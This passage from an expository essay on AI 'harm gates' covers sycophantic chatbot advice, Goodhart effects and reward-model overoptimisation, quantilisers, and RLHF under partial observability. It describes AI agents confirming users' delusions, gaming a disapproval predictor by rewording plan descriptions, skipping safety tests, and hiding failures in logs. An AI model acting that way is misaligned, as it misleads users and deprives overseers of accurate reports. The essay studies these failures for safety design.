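This evidence of a missed harm has limits. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended soon after reading the advice, and did not follow the friendships. They also had no neutral condition, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval, so part of each difference may come from the disapproving replies making people more contrite. In the imagined disputes, a popular vote determined who was in the wrong, which is a judgement and not a measurement of harm. In the real conflicts, being less willing to apologise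 harmed the person only if they would have been better off making peace.

A quality rating also does not measure whether a reply harmed anyone. A careful participant could have praised a reply and still recognised that it would damage the friendship. But if people commonly noticed that the flattering advice worked against them, one would expect them to rate it lower, and on average they rated it higher.

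### Approval in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar pattern in ordinary use by analysing 1,499,397 consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team wanted to find conversations that could disempower people, by which they mean leading them to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that do not reflect their own values, or act against those values.

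A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations where the question of disempowerment hardly arose, such as technical work, leaving 110,233 conversations. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each conversation's potential for three kinds of disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic gives the severe rates in its summary of the research.

| Kind of potential | What could go wrong | What counts as severe | Severe rate |
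|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false | The chatbot confirms a delusion or supplies invented facts | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The chatbot's values replace the user's | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user acts against their own values | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

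Moderate and severe cases were more common in personal subjects, with about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showing at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Reality distortion came more often from Claude agreeing with what the user already thought than from invented facts. In one severe pattern, people who suspected that relatives or government agencies were spying on them told Claude about everyday events such as technical glitches. Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED", and the suspicions grew over 30 to 50 exchanges or more.

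The rates in the table count conversations in which a person could be disempowered, and nobody knows how many people were harmed. Sharma and colleagues point out that a doctor has disempowerment potential over a patient, because the doctor controls the prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands the illness. Most patients are presumably better off for it. The ratings are also approximate. When a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same level for 74% of the 350 labels and came within one level for 96%.

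The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, of any of the three kinds, received a larger share of thumbs-up than the overall baseline. The pattern held across subjects. This gives no sign that users generally noticed a problem and objected to it. It doesn't prove that they like the distortion itself, because each rating covers a whole conversation and we don't know how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

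The results differ for cases that Sharma and colleagues call "actualized", where the conversation contained signs that the distortion had taken hold. The share of thumbs-up fell well below the baseline when people seemed to have sent a message or taken some other step that went against their values. It was also below the baseline for value judgement distortion, but that result deserves little weight because the researchers never found a confirmed example to check their classifier against. The share stayed above the baseline when people had adopted a false belief. Some of these people went on to end relationships or prepare public announcements, and most showed continued belief and no regret.

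The classifier identified misaligned actions partly by users' expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who regret what a chatbot helped them do tend to give it a thumbs-down, but someone who sent an equally damaging message and felt fine about it would often be left out of this group. The low ratings therefore show that regretful users are dissatisfied, but not what share of harmed users come to recognise and regret that they acted on bad advice. In the December sample, signs of actualized distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. The researchers regard these figures as likely lower bounds, because people seldom return to a conversation to report a bad outcome.

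Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is trained to predict which replies people prefer. Developers use such models as a reward when training chatbots. The researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations likely to invite a disempowering answer and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from samples of increasing size. If the model tended to score disempowering replies lower, their share among the selected replies should have fallen as the samples grew, but it barely changed.

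That preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so a clear fall would have been reassuring. Its neutral result is also weaker than the outright approval in the users' ratings. The result is limited by the artificial prompts and by a grader that sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference. Still, it directly tests a model of human preference on this kind of conduct, and the model did not reliably steer replies away from it.

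### A misjudged effect that someone measured

Unlike the advice experiments and the Claude study, a trial with software developers compared people's opinions with what happened to them afterwards, though for a much milder kind of setback. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, they randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools.

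Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had saved them 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. The developers were judging their own work, in a field they knew well, immediately after doing it, and they still mistook a slowdown for a speedup.

METR, the research organisation that ran the trial, no longer treats the slowdown as a guide to current tools. METR (2026) reported a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for the new developers was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out no effect.

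The true gain was probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The study therefore tended to miss the tasks on which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more people. It now thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but says its figures are only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

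The update changes the answer about speed, but the developers still misjudged their own speed in the first trial. One of them, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, finds it quite plausible that people were slower while believing they were faster, but stresses that the finding covers a selected kind of task and the tools of one period. The developer also accepts that the result should make them less confident when they feel that AI is speeding them up. Lost time is a small harm, if it is one at all, since the developers may have found the work easier or more enjoyable. The trial is useful here because it timed the work, and the developers' impressions did not match the measured times.

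### Small risks that frighten people

People also overestimate some harms. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked Americans how often various things kill people. On average, the participants thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, although diseases killed roughly 15 times as many. They greatly overestimated deaths from tornadoes and botulism, a rare kind of food poisoning, and underestimated common killers such as diabetes. The researchers' main explanation was that people judge how frequent something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tornadoes are easier to think of because they make the news, unlike most deaths from diabetes.

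Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reviews work in which several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies from most to least risky. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and a group of college students both ranked nuclear power first, while experts on risk ranked it twentieth. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, but the League members ranked them twenty-second. Lay people's risk ratings rose with what Slovic calls dread, a cluster of features that includes a feeling of no control and the possibility of a catastrophe.

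Another cluster in Slovic's analysis covers hazards that are new, invisible and slow to take effect, such as lead in drinking water. People overlook an invisible danger that nobody has mentioned, but once they hear about it, its invisibility can make it more frightening. A rater who reads "this plan adds a chemical that you can't see or taste" may object even if the chemical is harmless.

Some of the public's disagreement with experts isn't a mistake. Lay people asked to estimate the deaths from nuclear power in an average year gave low figures, but they still rated it as very risky because they were thinking of a possible disaster. Experts' ratings followed annual deaths more closely. Whether the public's rating counts as a false alarm therefore depends on how much weight the definition of harm gives to rare catastrophes.

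When people overrate a risk, avoiding it can lead to deaths. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove long distances instead of flying. Gerd Gigerenzer (2006) estimated in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* that this led to about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following twelve months. A harm gate based on the public's fears at the time might have blocked a travel assistant from suggesting flights and let it recommend driving, which was more dangerous.

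### Why more judges do not remove these errors

Designers who worry about unreliable judges usually hire more of them. As with the residents and the lead, this removes only the mistakes that people make independently. A formal model of correlated errors can quantify the mistakes they share, but the evidence already shows that these are often large.

Developers in the trial estimated, on average, that they took 20% less time, but the measured effect was 19% more, so their average was wrong by 39 percentage points. Asking a hundred times as many developers with the same impression would have cut the random error in their average to a tenth, but it would not have corrected the error they shared.

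The other studies also suggest that these errors occur across different people and subjects. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies affected people's judgement even after controlling for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, although people who liked AI more were somewhat more susceptible in one experiment. Sharma and colleagues found higher ratings for potentially disempowering conversations in every subject they examined. In Slovic's rankings, nuclear power would still have come first if the students had been combined with the League of Women Voters. Most of this evidence comes from Americans or from users of a single chatbot, so people elsewhere may make different errors or be less prone to these.

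Choosing different judges can correct an error that remains when more of the same judges are added. The experts in Slovic's study disagreed with the public about X-rays because they knew more about radiation, and the women at Cornell recognised a harm that the benefits office had no category for. But this requires that someone doesn't share the common error and that the designer knows whom to ask. In 1926, for example, the designer would have had to choose Alice Hamilton over a federal committee and most motorists.

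## How choosing actions that pass the predictor selects for missed harms

Choosing judges carefully can reduce the number of missed harms, but some will remain. These would be too rare to matter if the AI agent picked among permitted plans at random, but it picks the one with the highest task score. If harmful plans tend to score well, the few that pass the predictor will cluster at the top of the ranking, even though the agent is not trying to deceive anyone.

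### A thousand water plans

Suppose an agent draws up 1,000 plans for the town's water supply, 200 of them harmful. The harm gate stops 90% of the harmful plans and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmless | Harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Stopped | 40 | 180 | 220 |
| Permitted | 760 | 20 | 780 |

If the predictor is accurate, the 20 harmful plans that pass are all missed harms. They make up 2.6% of the permitted plans. An inspector who tested ten permitted plans at random would have about a three-in-four chance of finding nothing wrong.

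The task scores of the harmless plans are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Those of the harmful plans have the same spread but a mean of 2, because cutting corners saves money. The next table gives the expected number of permitted plans above various scores.

| Score above | Harmless plans | Harmful plans | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any score | 760 | 20 | 2.6% |
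| 0 | 380 | 19.5 | 5% |
| 2 | 17.3 | 10 | 37% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 95% |

Harmless plans greatly outnumber harmful ones overall, but very few harmless plans score above 3. The odds that a permitted plan with score x is harmful are (20/760) × e^(2x − 2), so a permitted plan that scores about 2.8 is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. The best permitted plan scores 3.9 on average.

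To find the probability that the best plan is harmful, write φ for the density of N(0, 1) and Φ(x) for the probability that a draw from it falls below x. Then

P(top plan is harmful) = ∫ 20 φ(x − 2) Φ(x − 2)¹⁹ Φ(x)⁷⁶⁰ dx ≈ 0.87

The integral adds up, over every score x, the chance that one harmful plan scores x while the other 19 harmful plans and all 760 harmless ones score lower. The highest-scoring plan is therefore harmful 87% of the time, even though 97.4% of the plans the gate permits are harmless.

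The agent becomes more likely to choose a harmful plan as it compares more permitted plans, even when the proportion of harmful ones stays the same. If it picks a permitted plan at random, the plan is harmful 2.6% of the time. If it picks the best of 39 permitted plans, one of them harmful, its choice is harmful about 45% of the time. With 7,800 permitted plans, 200 of them harmful, this rises to about 97%.

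The gate helps, since without it the top plan would be harmful more than 99% of the time. A better gate would help more, but even one that stopped 99% of the harmful plans would let two through, and one of those two would come first about a quarter of the time.

### The result depends on harm paying

This result depends on harmful plans having higher task scores. If their advantage were one point instead of two, the top permitted plan would be harmful about 31% of the time. If both groups followed N(0, 1), each permitted plan would be equally likely to come first, so the top plan would be harmful 20 times in 780, or 2.6%, the same as with a random pick. A larger search would not change that rate. If harm lowered the score, choosing the top plan would select harmful plans even less often.

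Whether harmful actions score higher than harmless ones will vary with the task and the kind of harm. In the experiments on sycophantic advice, people rated flattering replies higher, so an agent that maximised users' ratings would tend to select them. But selecting replies with the preference model that Sharma's team tested barely changed the share of disempowering ones, as we would expect if disempowering replies scored about the same as others.

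The example also assumes that the missed harms score as high as the harmful plans that the gate stops. The most profitable shortcuts may be the easiest to notice, which would leave missed harms with a smaller advantage. But some very profitable shortcuts may also be hard to notice. For example, leaving out a lead treatment that nobody can taste saves its whole cost and draws no complaints.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

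So far the agent has searched only for a high task score. When it also tries to lower q(x), for instance because the designer penalises high values, further errors appear. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's four forms of Goodhart's law, each of which can affect a disapproval predictor.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a measure differs from the goal by some error, so selecting on the measure also selects for lucky errors. Suppose a designer estimates q(x) for each of 1,000 plans by asking 25 residents, and 20% of the town would object to each plan. The chance that none of the 25 objects is 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4%, so around four plans will draw no objections by luck. An agent seeking the lowest estimated q(x) will choose one of those four.

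Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for a simple case of this. Let the measure be the true value X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. An option that measures m then has an expected true value of

m × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the true value and the error have equal variances, half of any apparent advantage is real. Searching harder still improves the true value, though by less than the measure suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this form of Goodhart's law seems easiest to beat, since a designer can use Bayes' rule to correct the estimates. But that depends on large errors being rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated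 among the top-scoring options.

In extremal Goodhart, the search leaves the range where the measure matched the goal. Suppose the predictor learned from safe plans with 0.2 to 1 milligram of chlorine per litre of water, and found that fewer residents object at lower doses. It will then rate a plan with no chlorine best. Residents might well like the taste, but nothing would kill the microbes. *Embedded Agency* considers this form harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system optimises further.

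Causal Goodhart arises when the measure and the goal share a cause, so changing one does not change the other. Poor treatment causes both brown water and illness, so the brown water that residents object to is usually dangerous. A filter that removes the colour but leaves the bacteria would lower q(x) without preventing any illness.

Adversarial Goodhart requires someone who games the measure on purpose. A contractor who profits from the chloramine plan might notice that the words "lead pipes" raise q(x) and leave them out of the description. An AI agent could do the same by trying many descriptions until one passed. A more capable agent might also change what the judges know.

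Only this last form involves anything like deceit, so a designer who trusts the agent's honesty still has to deal with the other three and with the selection effect in the water example.

### Thresholds and penalties under selection

The two kinds of harm gate put different pressure on the predictor. Under a threshold, once q(x) is low enough, the agent gains nothing by lowering it further. Under a penalty of λ = 10, cutting q(x) from 0.15 to 0.05 gains it a full point, as much as a standard deviation in the task score, so the agent keeps looking for plans that residents would mind less. The penalty helps if q(x) falls because the water is cleaner, but it makes the choice worse if q(x) falls because of a lucky sample or a colour filter.

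As with the river plan, a small penalty can let through plans that the residents would condemn. Suppose q(x) is 0.9 for the 220 plans that the threshold stops and 0.05 for the 780 that it permits. The best of the 180 stopped harmful plans scores about 4.7 on average, compared with 3.9 for the best permitted plan. At λ = 1 the penalties differ by 0.85 points, and about half the time the agent picks a plan that the residents would condemn. At λ = 10 they differ by 8.5 points, and the agent almost never picks one.

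The agent then takes the best of the 780 permitted plans, which is harmful 87% of the time, just as it is under the threshold. A threshold is safer when some rejected plans have very high scores, but a penalty better distinguishes a plan that 19% of residents dislike from one that nobody minds, since a threshold of 0.2 treats both the same.

### Features that the measure leaves out

In the water example, harm pays by assumption. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, derive a similar result from limited resources.

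In the model, a state of the world is a list of attributes that people care about, and true utility rises with each of them. Improving an attribute uses limited resources, so the attributes cannot all be at their maximum. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. An AI system maximises a proxy, a measure that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others.

One example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four values, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

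Suppose, for example, that no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with 2 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being. True utility, the sum of the four, is 16, and their squares add up to 80. The system can first use the spare resources to raise revenue and engagement to 3.7 each, which lifts true utility to about 19.5. After that, it can improve the proxy only by taking resources from diversity and well-being. It ends with 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for the other two, so true utility falls to 14.1, below the starting 16.

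Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest value there. If one were higher, the system could give up a little of it and use the freed resources to improve an attribute the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Low values for the omitted attributes may be outweighed by gains elsewhere, so their main theorem adds a condition, which Neth calls Compactness. For every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded, when the attributes' lowest possible values are ignored. No attribute can then keep rising or falling forever without breaking the constraint or pushing utility below u. By the theorem, this condition holds if and only if, for every u, every such proxy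 and every omitted attribute, true utility eventually drops to u or lower whenever that attribute's lowest possible value is low enough.

The model fits a harm gate quite closely. Residents notice the taste, colour and price of their water, and a predictor trained on their answers responds to the same things. Spending on lead protection neither improves the task score nor lowers q(x). An agent with a fixed budget can therefore raise its score by moving that money elsewhere, and it will keep doing so until it spends nothing on lead protection.

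### Neth's objections and replacements

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) accepts the result about omitted attributes but argues that Compactness does not explain why proxies fail. His example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, and true utility is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and the resource constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. A system that maximises x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0.

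Compactness holds here, but whether the proxy lowers utility depends on the starting point. From x = y = 3, utility falls from 6 to 4.25. From x = y = 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25, because beauty cannot fall below zero. The theorem guarantees a loss only if the lowest value of the omitted feature is low enough, and in the real world it may not be. Neth finds the compactness condition too weak in this respect.

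Neth also finds the compactness condition too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. If utility has a floor, then for any u below that floor, the set of qualifying states includes every state that satisfies the constraint. Since the condition ignores the lowest values, features can fall without limit within this set, so it is not compact. Neth's example replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which ranks the states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. Compactness then fails, but maximising x still leads to the same disappointing state.

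Neth proposes two conditions in its place:

- Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one feature that the proxy omits is above its lowest value.
- Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its lowest value now, and every feasible state where that feature is at its lowest is worse than the present state.

Given the first theorem, Minimal Balance implies that maximising the proxy can't produce the best outcome, and Actual Balance implies that maximising it eventually makes things worse than they are today. In Neth's example, Minimal Balance holds from both x = y = 2 and x = y = 3, because the best state contains some beauty. Actual Balance holds only from x = y = 3.

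Optimising a proxy is therefore better than doing nothing when the gains on the measured features outweigh the losses on the others, either because the present state is bad enough or because the omitted features matter little enough. A town that drinks untreated river water might be better off with the chloramine plan, despite the lead. A town with safe water probably satisfies Actual Balance, since no saving on its water bills would make up for removing all protection against lead. An agent can also do good by stopping before it has fully optimised the proxy, as in the content example, where utility rose to 19.5 before it fell.

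Neth also measures how far optimising the proxy falls short of the best possible state. In his example the loss is about 2.4 units of utility, so it would be worth sacrificing up to that much to identify and maximise true utility instead. For the waterworks, the cost of a laboratory test for lead would count toward that limit. His results describe only where optimisation ends up, not how soon the damage appears.

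### What experiments have found

Gao and colleagues were among the first to measure how true performance changes as a system optimises a learned measure. Human labels are expensive, so they used a large reward model, which scores how good a reply is, in place of people. This "gold" model compared pairs of replies to make 100,000 labels, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways and checked the results with the gold model. Best-of-n sampling generates n replies and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself to earn higher scores from the proxy.

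In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score closely followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the selected replies differ from what the model would ordinarily write, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. The researchers derived the formula from samples of up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more labels both reduced the damage.

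Of the three gaps between harm and q(x), the experiment measured only the one between judgement and prediction, because it treated the gold model's judgement as the truth. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, and mention labellers who choose options that only appear to match their preferences. They also point out that their models were too weak to game the proxy deliberately.

Later work found the same pattern in some other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) took the formula that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning and fitted it to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues ran experiments in many small simulated worlds, such as grids where an agent looks for an exit. True reward rose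 and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

They explain this geometrically. The possible ways of behaving form a many-sided solid, and each reward function points in a direction through it. As long as the true and proxy rewards point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction inside the solid also raises the true reward. Once the agent reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow the surface, and its new path may lower the true reward. A larger angle between the two rewards makes this more likely. So does more optimisation, because the path then meets more faces.

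Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a system can optimise with a given amount of data. In their theoretical model, the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. To test the dependence on M, they trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large gold model, and found that √log M fitted the best achievable gain well.

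Under this law, doubling the gain from extra data requires raising the number of comparisons, M, to its fourth power, for instance from 1,000 to a trillion. Collecting more labels is therefore a slow way to make strong optimisation safe, and it narrows only the gap between human judgement and the predictor's estimate of it.

### Searching less hard

One reply is that the agent should optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives this some theoretical support. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe, whereas random or simple behaviour is safe. For example, a robot with random settings falls over and does nothing worse. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount also produces valuable outcomes. The result covers objectives that score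 only outcomes, such as a task score for cheap and reliable water, so it does not directly apply to a gate that judges proposed actions.

One way to optimise less is to stop early. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule that halts optimisation when the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour becomes too small. To apply it, the designer needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. In their experiments the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it often stopped too soon and on average gave up 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

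The designer of a disapproval predictor would need to know how far q(x) is from harm, and can't learn this from the residents' answers. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive but reliable evaluation, such as expert judgement. For the water plans, this would mean laboratory tests.

Gao and colleagues tried a penalty on KL divergence, which discourages a system from moving far from its original behaviour. In their setting, the penalty worked like early stopping. The gold score depended only on how far the system had moved, so the penalty made the system stop sooner but did not improve its replies at a given distance.

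Neth discusses a less formal version that he calls "chill optimization". People optimise the best proxy they have, stop if things start getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. They don't need to measure true utility exactly, but they must notice when it falls and know that the optimisation caused the fall. Both can be difficult, as he acknowledges, particularly when effects are delayed; with leaded petrol, they took about half a century.

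Another approach is to choose less greedily. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces Jessica Taylor's proposal for quantilisers, developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, meaning some ordinary way of picking actions at random. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution. (This q is a fixed number, unrelated to the predictor q(x).)

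A quantilizer's safety comes from a bound on expected harm. Restricting the choice to the top fraction q of actions makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If harm is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This holds even if the designer knows nothing about which actions are harmful.

For the water plans, the base distribution is a random pick from the 780 permitted plans, and each harmful plan counts as one unit of harm. Twenty of the 780 plans, or 2.6%, are harmful. With q = 10%, the quantiliser picks from the top 78, so the probability of harm is at most 10 × 2.6%, or 26%. It would be that high if all 20 harmful plans were in the top 78. On average about 15 of them are, so the actual rate is close to 19%.

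| How the agent picks | Bound on harm | Actual rate of harm | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 780 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 0.05 |
| At random from the top half | 5.1% | 5.0% | 0.9 |
| At random from the top 10% | 26% | 19% | 1.95 |
| At random from the top 8 plans | none | over 60% | 3.1 |
| The top plan | none | 87% | 3.9 |

Quantilising at 10% cuts the rate of harm from 87% to 19% and halves the average score, from 3.9 to 1.95. Part of that loss doesn't matter, because the highest scores came mostly from cutting corners. The best harmless plan scores about 3.2 on average, so the quantiliser gives up about 1.2 points compared with an agent that could recognise harm. It also does better than choosing the best of a smaller pool of 39 permitted plans, which scores 2.5 on average but selects a harmful plan 45% of the time.

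A 19% rate of harm is still high for a town's water. If the agent made ten such choices, each from a fresh set of plans, the chance that at least one was harmful would be about 88%, roughly the same as for a single choice of the top plan. A tenfold bound is useful when the base distribution is very safe. If only one permitted plan in 100,000 were harmful, the quantiliser would have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a harmful one.

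The designer therefore needs to know the rate of harm in the base distribution. The predictor cannot be used to measure it, because it rates the plans whose harms it misses as acceptable. Auditing a random sample of permitted plans for actual harm would give an estimate, but only while the agent draws its plans in the same way. If the agent learns which plans pass and score well, and starts proposing more of them, the rate may rise well above 2.6% before the quantiliser chooses.

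## Changing what the judges see and believe

So far the residents have stayed the same while the agent searched through plans, but a plan can also change what residents learn about their water, how they interpret it and what they will tolerate. Any of these changes can lower predicted disapproval, so an agent looking for low disapproval may choose such a plan even if nobody meant to mislead anyone.

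### From an action to a verdict

Suppose the predictor learned from verdicts that people gave after a plan had run, such as complaints or ratings. Its estimate q(x) then forecasts how residents will judge plan x once they have lived with it. A chain of causes connects the plan to that verdict:

action → outcome → what the judges observe → what they believe → whether they disapprove

How the waterworks treats the water affects whether it contains lead. Residents see signs of this, such as a newspaper report, and form a belief about the water. They disapprove if the water they believe they are getting falls short of their standards. An action can lower disapproval by changing the water, what residents see, what they believe, or their standards.

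| What changes | Example | Disapproval | Harm from lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Replace the lead pipes | Falls | Falls |
| What residents observe | Stop publishing the results of lead tests | Falls | Stays |
| What residents believe | Blame children's symptoms on a virus | Falls | Stays |
| Residents' standards | Persuade people that a little lead is the price of cheap water | Falls | Stays |

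Only the new pipes reduce the harm. The other changes may add to it, because parents who blame a virus will keep giving their children the water. A predictor trained only on verdicts can't score the pipes higher, since a satisfied resident produces the same label in every row.

### The plan that never tests

An agent can lower disapproval without hiding anything, by not checking for harm. Under plan A, the waterworks tests the water every month. In 5% of years it finds lead, tells the residents and fixes the problem, and in those years the residents call the plan harmful. Under plan B, the waterworks never tests, so the residents don't learn of any lead and don't object.

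Predicted disapproval is therefore 5% for plan A and close to zero for plan B. A harm gate with a threshold of 0.03 blocks plan A, which includes the tests, and permits plan B, which skips them. A penalty with λ = 100 takes 5 points off plan A's score and almost nothing off plan B's, and plan B also uses no resources on tests.

Suppose clean water has a 5% chance of becoming contaminated with lead at the start of each year, and the lead stays until someone removes it. If each problem under plan A lasts about a month, residents will have contaminated water for about half a month over ten years, on average. Under plan B, the chance that the water contains lead in year k is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. Adding this up over ten years gives an average of about 2.4 years of contaminated water, nearly 60 times as much. Yet plan A has a 40% chance of causing at least one outcry in that time.

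Under the comparison test, if the choice was between plans A and B, the outcry over plan A is a false alarm, because testing left the residents better off, and plan B is a missed harm. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of the residents' reactions would rank the two plans in the wrong order.

### When judges see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this kind about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF is a common way of training chatbots in which the reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of results.

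Let s be everything that happens in one episode, and let G(s) be its return, meaning its total value according to the judge's own values. The judge sees only some observations of s and uses them to form a belief about which episodes might have occurred. The judge's estimate of the return, G_obs(s), is the average of G over that belief. When comparing two episodes, the judge tends to choose the one with the higher estimate, and does so more reliably as the difference grows. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the judge had seen everything, so it learns G_obs instead of G.

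The judge can make two errors about an episode:

- **Overestimation:** E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- **Underestimation:** E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

At least one of them is always zero, so G_obs = G + E⁺ − E⁻. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Averaging over the episodes that a policy π produces gives

V_obs(π) = V(π) + Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

where V is the policy's true average return, V_obs is the return it appears to have, and the bars mark averages. Now suppose that RLHF arrives at a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse. V_obs has gone up and V has gone down, so either overestimation has grown or underestimation has shrunk.

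Lang and colleagues name the two possibilities. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better than the best policy and the judge overestimates it more. It shows *overjustification* if it is worse than the best policy and the judge underestimates it less. They prove that a policy that looks best without being best must do at least one of these. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result in terms of size. The policy must gain at least as much from the judge's errors as it loses in true value.

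Invented values for the water plans show how deceptive inflation arises. Suppose a year of clean water is worth 0, a year in which the waterworks finds and fixes lead is worth −1, and a year in which residents unknowingly drink lead is worth −10. Over one year that starts with clean water, plan A averages −0.05, and residents see the full loss. Plan B averages −0.5. But if residents who hear no bad news put the chance of lead at 1 in 1,000, they value a year under plan B at −0.01, so it looks better to them than plan A.

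The residents would prefer Plan A as long as they put the chance of lead above 0.5%. The true figure is 5%, so they could underestimate the danger almost tenfold and still favour testing. Plan B also doesn't involve lying. Lang and colleagues base their notion of deception on a definition that requires someone to induce false beliefs, but their formula counts any increase in overestimation, including one caused by silence.

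Overjustification is the opposite problem, in which an agent wastes resources on reassuring its judges. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next steps. A waterworks facing suspicious residents might spend its pipe budget on daily bulletins about water that is already clean.

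The type of failure can depend on what the judge infers from missing information. In another of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. If the user trusts a log without errors, training rewards the assistant for hiding failures. If the user distrusts a short log, training rewards a long one that the user would rather not read.

A harm gate uses yes-or-no verdicts instead of returns, but similar arithmetic applies. Disapproval differs from harm only through missed harms and false alarms. If one plan does more harm than another but draws less disapproval, it must have more missed harms or fewer false alarms, and Plan B has both.

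### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes a single judge with fixed values who chooses by estimated return, and a system that learns from unlimited comparisons. It also assumes that events fully determine what the judge observes, but it holds however careless the judge's beliefs are. Lang and colleagues accept that real people don't choose by estimated return, but they consider the assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

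The judge must also not know the policy. A perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the waterworks behaves would know how often plan B leaves lead in the water and could mark the plan down without seeing any tests, so apparent and true return would agree.

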